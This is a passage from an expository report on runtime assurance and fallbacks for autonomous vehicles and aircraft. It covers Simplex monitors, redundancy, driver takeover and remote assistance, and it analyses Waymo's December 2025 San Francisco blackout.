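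Requiring two different monitors to agree also removes false alarms, and it need not take extra time if they run in parallel. But it misses every failure that only one of them detects. Letting either monitor raise the alarm catches those failures but causes more false alarms. In the runway experiment, three monitors together rejected far more correct answers than any one of them did alone.

### When every monitor agrees with the error

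In a silent failure, the system is wrong and no monitor raises an alarm. This can happen even when every monitor works as designed, if they all depend on the same mistaken picture of the surroundings.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a perception system that cannot detect white trucks against clouds. The system uses an internal model of the street to predict what the sensors should report next, and treats a large difference as a sign of error. When such a truck is ahead, the model omits it and predicts no truck. The processed sensor data match this prediction, so the comparison reveals no error before the collision. A separate safety component that checks planned movements against the same model has the same blind spot. Even if its own software has no faults, it will approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the model.

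Silent failures limit how much additional monitors can help. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of the taxi's hazardous failures, and 4% of those failures are silent to both. Together, the monitors miss at least 4%, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. Adding a third monitor that uses the same perception cannot reduce this below 4%.

A monitor with its own source of information, such as separate sensors or different software processing the same sensor data, can detect some of these failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses detectors that miss people even though their internal features look normal. The method adds a large, separately trained vision model and looks for mismatches in meaning between it and the detector. Both models may still fail on some scenes, and each extra source of disagreement causes more false alarms.

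Events over time can also expose an error that no single image reveals. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that has been tracking a vehicle ahead when the vehicle suddenly disappears from view. Vehicles do not vanish, so the system can infer that something undetected is blocking the view, add it to the model and drive more cautiously. This works only because the system had already detected the vehicle. If the white truck was never in the model, nothing disappears from it, and the taxi needs a sensor that can detect the truck by other means.

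## Switching to a fallback

After an alarm, something more trustworthy than the failing system has to take control. Engineers can pair a controller that nobody can verify, such as a trained neural network, with a simple one that they can verify, and add a monitor and a switch to determine which is in charge. This is the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally intended for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while the system ran.

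For example, a program can sort a list with a fast new routine, then use a short verified program to check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow but proven routine sorts the list again, so the final result is correct even if the new routine is faulty. A vehicle is harder to protect because it cannot undo a wrong command, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe.

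### The switching rule

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between states in which nothing bad has happened yet and states from which the system can stay safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit it, but no brakes could prevent the crash. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on.

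At each check, the monitor computes every state the system could reach before the next check. If all of them are in the recoverable set, the advanced controller keeps control until then. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

If the system starts in the recoverable set, it never leaves, regardless of how the advanced controller works. While the advanced controller is in charge, the rule guarantees that the state will still be recoverable at the next check. When the simple controller takes over, it starts from a recoverable state and, by definition, keeps the system in the set. The same reasoning applies at every later check.

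Suppose the taxi's monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, so up to 0.3 seconds could pass before braking begins. If a faulty controller accelerated at 3 metres per second squared throughout that time, a taxi travelling at 50 km/h would cover 4.3 metres and reach 53 km/h. On wet leaves, it would then need another 27 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback as soon as the clear road ahead falls below about 32 metres, or 20 metres on a dry road. With only one check a second, the threshold on wet leaves would rise to 57 metres. All these figures are illustrative.

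Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, so the monitor only has to make a simple comparison. The calculation is easy for a taxi braking in a straight line but often infeasible for a machine with many interacting variables. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the recovery at every check. It accepts the advanced controller's command only if the simulated recovery from the resulting state avoids all harm and ends in a state where the system can safely remain. That might be a standstill for a ground vehicle, a holding circle for an aeroplane, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate as the recovery gets longer.

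In the simplest algorithms that Hobbs and colleagues give, the monitor tests only the one state that the requested command should lead to, which is enough if the model is exact. For a vehicle that may skid, the monitor has to test a range of possible states.

### What engineers must prove

The architecture moves the burden of proof from the advanced controller to the four other parts.

| Part | What engineers must prove | Example for the taxi |
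|---|---|---|
| Recoverable set | From every state in it, the simple controller can avoid harm despite real limits on steering and braking | The assumed braking is available on the worst surface in the operational design domain |
| Monitor | It never treats an unrecoverable state as recoverable, and it finishes each check on time | It never overestimates the clear distance by more than the margin allows |
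| Switch | It changes over in time, and the advanced controller cannot block it | A frozen main computer cannot keep control of the brakes |
| Simple controller | It performs the recovery that the set assumes, and it is available when needed | It can brake in its lane using its own power supply |

Engineers do not have to prove that the advanced controller is correct, stable or even predictable. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex, and that engineers do not need to repeat it when the controller changes. This is a large advantage if developers often retrain a taxi's networks, since each retraining weakens the evidence from earlier driving.

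In one version of this design, engineers do not need to verify the backup controller that proposes recovery paths. The monitor simulates each path before accepting it, and the system stores the last one that passed. If the backup fails to find a new path that passes, the system follows the stored one. Engineers still have to verify the monitor's check and the system's ability to follow the stored path.

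The advanced controller still needs some assurance of its own. Hobbs and colleagues regard runtime assurance as an addition to some confidence in that controller. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the explicit minimum set by aviation practice. Civil aviation gives each function a development assurance level from A, the most demanding, to E. If the monitor, switch and backup must meet level A, the function they guard must still meet at least level C. Engineers must also show that the monitor detects every failure condition of that function under all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor.

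Fenn and colleagues think isolation could satisfy the last requirement, but they doubt whether a learned function can satisfy the other two. There is no agreed way to show that a neural network has reached a given assurance level, and unanticipated failures are the hardest to detect.

The boundary around the guarded function must also account for any components it shares with the monitor. Suppose a program crops and brightens the taxi's camera images before they reach the neural network. If the monitor uses the same processed images, a fault in that program can corrupt the input to both. Engineers must either assure the program to the same level as the monitor or give the monitor its own input.

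### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies runtime assurance to a human pilot. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

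In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor told him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen that distance in little more than three seconds.

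The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to acceptance of the system. Pilots can turn it off, and one pilot predicted that a single needless recovery would probably make them do so. To find out when a recovery counts as needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. The designers used the results to define a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts within 1.5 seconds of the point at which it would barely clear the ground.

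The recovery can itself be dangerous, so under the "do no harm" requirements it must not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation unit is faulty, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The 2016 save is strong evidence that the system can work, since the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was still diving, but it does not give a success rate. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a reliability of 98% increased test pilots' trust, but they do not define the figure. If it means that 98 of every 100 necessary recoveries succeed, the system would prevent nearly all such crashes but fall far short of the reliability that airliners need for critical functions.

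Auto GCAS also monitors a hazard that is unusually easy to detect. The ground does not move, the map is available in advance, and ordinary flight instruments measure the aircraft's position. The taxi's monitor has none of these advantages in detecting pedestrians.

### Filters, checkers and separate safety systems

A Simplex switch replaces an unsafe command outright. A command filter changes it as little as possible. At each step, the filter chooses the permitted command u that is closest to the requested command u_des:

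minimise (u − u_des)², subject to the safety condition

For the taxi approaching a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance to it, v the taxi's speed and a the available braking deceleration. The spare distance is then h = d − v²/(2a). A typical safety condition limits the rate at which h can shrink to a constant multiple of h, so the taxi must use up its spare distance more slowly as less of it remains. If the constant is 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ a(h/v − 1), where u is acceleration and a negative value means braking.

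Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h on wet leaves, where a is 4 metres per second squared. At 50 metres from the obstacle, the filter lets it accelerate at up to 3.5 metres per second squared, and at 40 metres at up to 0.6. At 30 metres the taxi must brake at 2.3 or more, and at 24 metres it must brake fully. These figures ignore delays, but they show why passengers would notice a filter less than a switch that does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. However, a filter needs more computation than a switch, and its safety condition is harder to derive for complicated machines.

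A doer and checker pair is simpler. One component proposes an action, and a more trusted one allows or blocks it. Fenn and colleagues call this active-monitor parallel design. Nothing replaces a blocked output, so the design suits functions whose loss does little harm, such as an optional display. A plain backup can replace a lost function, but it relies on the main component to detect its own failure. The Simplex arrangement combines a checker with a backup.

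Engineers can also build the safety system as a physically separate machine, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue for in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. In nuclear power stations, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe them, one system runs the plant, a separate one intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. The second system need not be highly assured, because it is mainly valuable for making emergency shutdowns rare, as they are disruptive and expensive.

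Separation is also attractive for robots that inspect nuclear sites. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends never connecting a learned classifier directly to the actuators. A "governor" that is easier to analyse should check the classifier's output first. Physical controls, such as a mechanical stop on the robot's arm or a contact switch that cuts power to its wheels, can also constrain the robot. Both work even if the robot's software fails, but they assume that stopping is safe, so they would be a poor choice for a drone in flight.

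Unmanned aircraft have a dedicated standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International published in 2017 and revised in 2021. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition followed the Simplex pattern and required extensive verification of the monitor, switch and backup, while the revision also allowed filters. The standard provides for several recovery functions side by side, such as ones to avoid the ground, avoid other aircraft and stay out of forbidden airspace.

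Recoveries can conflict. For example, an aircraft might have to climb into forbidden airspace to avoid a hill. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and accepts that the aircraft may break the other limit. Another combines the recoveries so that the system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but this costs much more to develop. The taxi has the same problem if one guard brakes for a stopped car while another forbids stopping on a level crossing. It is better to keep the taxi from entering the crossing until there is room on the far side. This preserves what Hobbs and colleagues call viability, which means that no action may leave the system without a safe option later.

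The choice between these designs depends mainly on what the system can do when its advanced controller is wrong. If doing nothing is safe, a checker or a power cut is enough. If the system needs one well-defined manoeuvre to reach safety, a switch is easier to verify than a filter. A filter is worth its complexity when interventions are frequent and the system must otherwise keep working. None of these designs helps if the steering fails while the vehicle is moving, because the vehicle then needs a second steering channel.

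### Redundant channels and common causes

Redundancy keeps an essential function going by providing more than one way to perform it. Its value depends heavily on how often one event disables every channel. Suppose the taxi has two steering channels, each failing once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in a given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

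If 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared compartment, common causes alone disable both channels with a probability of 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million, per hour. This is 500 times the probability that both would fail if their failures were independent. The table shows the effect of other shares of common-cause failures on an illustrative fleet of 100 taxis that each drive 20 hours a day.

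| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both channels fail in a given hour | Average time between double failures in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 137 years |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 12 years |
| 1% | 1 in 990,000 | 16 months |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 100 days |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 50 days |

A third channel does not improve the 5% case if the same causes disable all three. Making each channel ten times more reliable reduces double failures only tenfold, but would reduce them a hundredfold if the failures were independent. If the taxi stops within a minute of losing one channel, the other is very unlikely to fail independently in that time, but stopping quickly does not help when a common cause has already disabled both.

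A backup can also fail unnoticed while on standby. If the taxi tests its second channel only once every 20 hours of driving, an average of 10 hours will have passed since the last test when the channel is needed. The chance that it has already failed is then about 1 in 1,000. Even with no common causes, double failures are ten times as frequent as the simple multiplication would give. Testing the backup before every trip removes most of this risk.

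The 5% is an assumption, and the share can be far higher for software. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to build the channels differently, which is called design diversity. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated learned components are prone to correlated faults, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

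Diversity helps, but it is hard to say how much, since separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Diversity also takes development effort. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, summarises Sha's finding that dividing a fixed effort among different versions can make a system either more or less reliable. A simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions matters most. For the taxi, this favours a small verified brake controller over a second full driving system.

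### Guarding learned controllers

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a path-following mobile robot. They trained the advanced controller to imitate examples and gave the robot several verified controllers to fall back on. As the robot moves, the system constructs the recoverable region for the current conditions and selects the backup that suits them. They tested the design first with equations, then in a detailed simulator that included effects the model omitted, and finally on a physical robot. The design kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the learned controller made errors.

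The hardware test makes this better evidence than a simulation alone. But the task suits Simplex well, because a few numbers describe the robot's position and motion relative to its path, and safety can be defined using those numbers. The result does not show that a guard could stop an autonomous taxi from hitting a cyclist that its network failed to detect.

A system can also have a conventional fallback that does not guard its learned part. Fenn and colleagues examine a collision-avoidance design for drones in which neural networks replace most of a large table of manoeuvres. The system still uses the table in situations where the networks performed poorly during development. The design saves memory and power, but the networks have no backup in the situations they handle, so engineers must assure them as fully as if they worked alone.

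For software agents, no equation corresponds to the taxi's stopping distance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate, similar to Simplex, that admits or rejects each change an agent submits to cloud computing infrastructure before the change takes effect. The gate can strictly enforce the admission procedure, but the judgement that a change is appropriate remains probabilistic. For these agents, the nearest equivalent to a recoverable state may be one that the operator can restore. Deleting a database is recoverable while a tested copy exists, so a simple verified rule could forbid an agent to delete the last copy, whatever reason the agent gives.

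*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a practical complement to design and testing while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. That description fits these results, which support guarding a learned controller when engineers can define and measure danger without relying on that controller. They provide much less evidence about other cases.

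### Guards that intervene too often

Recoverable sets are usually too small, because engineers leave out any state that they cannot prove recoverable. If the taxi's monitor always assumes wet leaves, it requires 32 metres of clear road at 50 km/h, even on a dry day, when 20 metres would be enough. If it also assumes that the car in front could stop instantly, the taxi must stay 2.3 seconds behind it. In city traffic, other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the taxi would brake each time.

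Engineers can enlarge the set by assuming less pessimistic conditions. If they design the guard for a car ahead that needs at least 14 metres to stop, the required gap falls to 18 metres, but that car could stop in a shorter distance if it hit a lorry. Measuring the road's grip would allow shorter gaps on dry days, but the safety argument would then depend on the measurement. Fenn and colleagues criticise a similar method, in which software uses a learned estimate of a quantity such as grip and substitutes the worst-case value only when the estimate is uncertain. A network can report low uncertainty when its estimate is wrong, and aviation rules require a margin for conditions that nobody foresaw.

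Another remedy is to give the system more ways to recover. A taxi that can brake or steer into an empty lane can recover from more states than one that can only brake. A related system for preventing aircraft collisions chooses from nine manoeuvres and can wait until only one would still work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar-based braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras for motorways. Each added manoeuvre or guard reduces needless interventions but gives engineers more to verify, including the component that selects the guard.

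A guard can also switch back and forth rapidly, which is known as chatter. Suppose the taxi's guard brakes at 32 metres and releases the brakes as soon as the state is recoverable again. The advanced controller then accelerates, the guard brakes again, and the cycle can repeat several times a second. In principle the safety proof still holds, because it allows any sequence of switches within the recoverable set. But the proof applies to a model, which may not account for a real vehicle's worn brakes, delayed actuators and standing passengers. Badly timed switching can also make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own.

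One solution is to release control at a different threshold, for example only when the taxi has 10 metres more than it needs. Another is to keep the simple controller in charge until it completes the recovery, as Auto GCAS does, or until a person resets the system. Jäger and colleagues analyse the switching itself, so their proof covers changes from one backup to another.

Published accounts disagree about whether switches or filters chatter more. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switches and recommend filters for their smoothness, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters. Both can be right, because a filter that is smooth in a continuous mathematical model may alternate between commands when it runs in discrete steps near a limit, so engineers should measure chatter on the actual vehicle.

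### Guards that share the controller's perception

The most serious limitation is that a guard relying on the controller's perception of the street misses whatever the controller misses. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a guard unassurable, even if engineers have thoroughly verified its code.

Some autonomous systems can rely on conventional components to detect when a fallback is needed and to carry it out. For example, a conventional navigation unit can tell whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace, and a conventional controller can turn it back. Designers can also change the task to make this possible. A shuttle bus on its own track needs much less perception than one that shares the road with pedestrians.

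For a taxi on ordinary streets, the closest equivalent is a separate emergency braking system with its own radar and no learned components. It would stop for a large object ahead without having to identify it. But many collisions do not come from straight ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million American crashes into 37 types. They also cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with side-on collisions at junctions. A braking system this crude also stops for harmless objects. The main system might correctly identify a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, but the braking system might then stop the taxi in front of a lorry.

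A guard with learned perception could respond earlier and more gently, but engineers would then have to assure that perception too. *Synergistic Simplex* takes this direction, applying the architecture to perception instead of control and letting the safety component and the learned component cooperate. Cooperation can reduce unnecessary fallbacks, but any exchange between the components could also let an error in one cause an error in the other.

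Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred arrangement for cars resembles the layers in a nuclear plant. The main driving system uses learned perception, and a differently built safety system, also with learned perception, corrects many of its errors. A conventional emergency system stands behind both. The middle system might change lanes to avoid the cardboard box early enough that the emergency brakes do not engage. Only the emergency system supports a strong safety claim, and only for hazards that its simple sensors can detect. The taxi may still depend on learned perception to detect a child stepping out from between parked cars.

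## Handing the problem to a driver or a remote assistant

A fallback can also be a person, either someone in the vehicle or a remote employee. People can often make sense of a scene that developers didn't foresee, but they need time to understand it, and each can deal with only one vehicle at a time.

### Asking a driver to take over

A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, such as on a motorway, while the person behind the wheel does something else. When the car approaches the end of those conditions or detects a fault, it issues a takeover request, usually a chime and a message, sometimes with a vibrating seat. The driver takes over by steering, braking or pressing a button. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings get stronger, and eventually the car stops by itself. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car must wait at least ten seconds after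 the request before it begins this stop, unless it has a severe failure.

The car has to keep driving during those ten seconds. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres, which is beyond the reliable range of many car sensors. A takeover request therefore suits changes that the car can anticipate, such as a motorway exit on its map. If a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, the car reaches it in under three seconds and has to brake or steer without help. So a car with a human fallback still needs steering and brakes that keep working after a failure.

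Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Mean takeover times for the experimental conditions averaged about 2.7 seconds, but ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster to requests they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones.

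An average is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer mean had a wider spread. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without urgency, and takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. But suppose, for illustration, that one takeover in 100 takes longer than ten seconds and that 10,000 cars each issue one request a week. About 14 cars a day would then have to stop by themselves, many in a motorway lane.

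Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand the situation. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With five seconds, the drivers decided sooner but generally responded worse. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so measuring takeover time only to the first touch of the wheel understates how long the handover takes. It is hard to say how far these results carry over to the road. Volunteers expect something to happen, which should make them faster than a driver two hours into a journey, but they are in no danger, which may make them slower.

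Constant supervision is not a reliable alternative. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track until it failed to avoid an object in the road. Twenty-one hit the object even though they were watching the road, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

None of this works for the hypothetical taxi. It has no steering wheel, and its passenger may be asleep, drunk or 15 years old, so its human fallback has to be outside the vehicle.

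### Remote driving, assistance and monitoring

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes using live video. In remote assistance, the person only supplies a fact, approves a plan or suggests a path. In remote monitoring, the person watches vehicles and steps in without waiting for a request.

The fullest public account of these arrangements comes from letters that seven American operators sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only advise the truck, which acts on their advice only if it can do so safely. Five other operators described much the same arrangement. Tesla was the exception because its staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road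 at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it wrote.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels 4.2 metres in that time, before the remote driver has begun to react. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels only 1.3 metres.

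The operators' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the senator's office treats the variation as a safety risk for remote assistance too. The risk seems overstated for a stationary vehicle that checks each suggestion against its current surroundings, and the office notes that nobody has established what delay makes assistance dangerous. The wait for somebody to answer the request matters far more, because it can be thousands of times longer than the transmission delay.

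All seven operators refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and only Waymo published a useful staffing figure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per assistant is lower, because the whole fleet is not out at once. According to Waymo's letter, about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines.

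An assessor cannot judge that ratio without knowing how often vehicles request help. One assistant for 43 vehicles is ample if each vehicle needs help once a day, but far too few if each needs it every few minutes. Waymo adds that requests per mile have fallen over time, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

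### What has to go right

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) breaks successful assistance into five steps. The vehicle must detect its difficulty and reduce the immediate risk, its call must get through, a skilled assistant must be free, the assistant must come to understand the scene, and the assistant must have the authority to act or be able to reach somebody who has it. If each step works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five work about 95% of the time, so about one difficulty in 20 goes unresolved.

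Remote assistance cannot help with a failure the vehicle does not detect, because the vehicle never requests help. Waymo's assistants do not watch its cars continuously, so they cannot be relied on to notice such a failure either. Even a prompt connection can come too late. The Cruise robotaxi had already begun to pull over when remote staff connected.

Most operators have planned for a lost connection. Motional and Nuro wrote that their vehicles go to a safe state, and Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Even when the connection works, there may be nobody free to answer. Aurora covers both cases by requiring that a truck remain safe if no specialist responds "for whatever reason", for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and can move work to another centre, call in more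 staff or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

An assistant can also answer promptly but wrongly. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi approached a stopped school bus that had its red lights on and stop signs out. Koopman recounts that the robotaxi sent a request to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the robotaxi illegally passed the bus, as three human drivers had. The senator's office wondered whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence. That is unlikely, because the staff without such licences work in the Philippines.

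Operators say that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, and sometimes the vehicles can. If an assistant suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, the vehicle can wait. But it can check advice only against what it already perceives. In Austin, the software could not settle the question itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

A remote assistant's authority often depends on rank. Waymo reserves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police, for a senior team in the United States. Junior assistants must pass these cases on, which is sensible, but each transfer takes time and adds to the smaller team's workload. Koopman objects to the claim that assistants have no safety role. In his view, anyone whose answer changes what the vehicle does has a safety role, regardless of who is formally driving.

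### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a company blog post, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The post also says that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

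Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They had few problems for the first few hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling back some cars because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, assistants took longer to respond, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

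The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That is fewer than two stops per vehicle, but it adds up to at least 53 hours of standing still. In over 96% of the stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others retrieved it by hand. The 96% figure doesn't account for how long the stops lasted, so a stop that blocked a junction for half an hour counts as resolved without retrieval if the car then drove away.

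*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, identifies 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car fully blocked the street for firefighters on their way to a burning building.

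The outage thus overloaded both the queue of cars waiting for assistants and the queue of dispatchers waiting for someone to move the cars. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the same hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response.

The two accounts differ on several points.

| Point | Waymo | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | No notable problems until about 5 pm | A car obstructed firefighters at the substation at about 2:20 pm, and hotline calls began at about 3 pm |
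| After the suspension at 5:55 pm | Staff sped up parking and recalls | Reports of incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm |
| Cars that emergency crews moved | Two known cases | At least four |
| Meaning of the 1,593 stops | A poor measure of the effect on traffic, because many had other causes | Hard to judge without times and places, which Waymo keeps confidential |

The two sides disagree partly because they collected their figures differently. Waymo counted events in its vehicle logs, and the city counted reports from people who had other work to do, so the agency believes its count is much too low. But the rise from six incidents to 42 includes some trouble the blackout would have caused with any kind of vehicle. The two sides nearly agree on retrievals. The city inferred up to 64 from Waymo's percentage, and officials at a hearing in March spoke of more than 60, according to Wang (2026),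 in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have mishandled an overload of requests. Waymo's account fits the third possibility. Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called it an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The peak in reports after 5:55 supports his view, since a suspended fleet still has to get off jammed streets.

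Waymo's descriptions of its system are also hard to reconcile. In its letter to the senator, Waymo describes assistance as a source of extra context, which a car may request even when it can confidently proceed. In its filing, Waymo explains that cars at dark signals wait until an assistant has dealt with the request, which means those cars needed assistance before they could move. Smith writes that a system which pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

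Waymo has made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without sending a request. At the March hearing, the company took full responsibility for that evening's "communication gaps", although it had argued in its January filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's proceeding.

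The second change reduces the confirmation requests that caused the overload, but it also removes a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution. If a car misreads a junction during the next blackout, nobody will be there to correct it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the check is no longer necessary, but they would be better evidence if Waymo had published how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did.

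### How a queue stops a fleet

A simple model shows why the trouble came so suddenly. Suppose 800 taxis share 30 assistants, each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, and a taxi stands still after sending a request until it gets an answer. Together, the assistants can then answer 60 requests a minute.

If each taxi sends one request per hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive every minute. The assistants are busy 22% of the time, and almost every taxi gets help immediately.

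Now suppose that a blackout raises the rate to one request for every two minutes of driving. If all 800 taxis kept moving, they would send 400 requests a minute, but the assistants can handle only 60, so a queue forms. Waiting taxis send no further requests, so the queue stops growing when only 120 taxis are still moving, which together send 60 requests a minute. The other 680 are waiting, and since the assistants release 60 a minute, the mean response takes 680/60, or about 11 minutes.

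| Driving time between requests | Mean time to an answer | Taxis standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 seconds | 7 |
| 20 minutes | about 30 seconds | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 500 |
| 2 minutes | 11 minutes 20 seconds | 680 |

The service works well until each taxi needs help about once every 13 minutes, and then it deteriorates fast. If the higher rate affects every taxi at once, more than 600 are standing still within five minutes. If a manager takes an hour to suspend the service, it will already have stopped by then.

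This is not apparent on a quiet day. Ten assistants could still handle the same fleet at one request an hour, so the other 20 might seem unnecessary. But with only ten, the fleet would reach its limit at one request every 40 minutes.

Doubling the assistants to 60 would still leave 560 taxis stopped, with a mean response time of nearly five minutes. Removing the queue would take about 160 assistants. Cutting requests by about 85% would also remove it, which supports Waymo's approach of telling the cars about the outage. Without either change, the operator would have to withdraw all but about 150 taxis before they got stuck.

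The model does not reconstruct the events of 20 December, because Waymo has not published its request rate and its cars may resolve a request without an answer. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that every answered taxi can drive away. Smith observed robotaxis blocking one another, and an answer to the second car in a line is useless until the first has moved. The assistants would need to see which car to free first, but Smith suspects that systems designed to treat each vehicle separately make this difficult.

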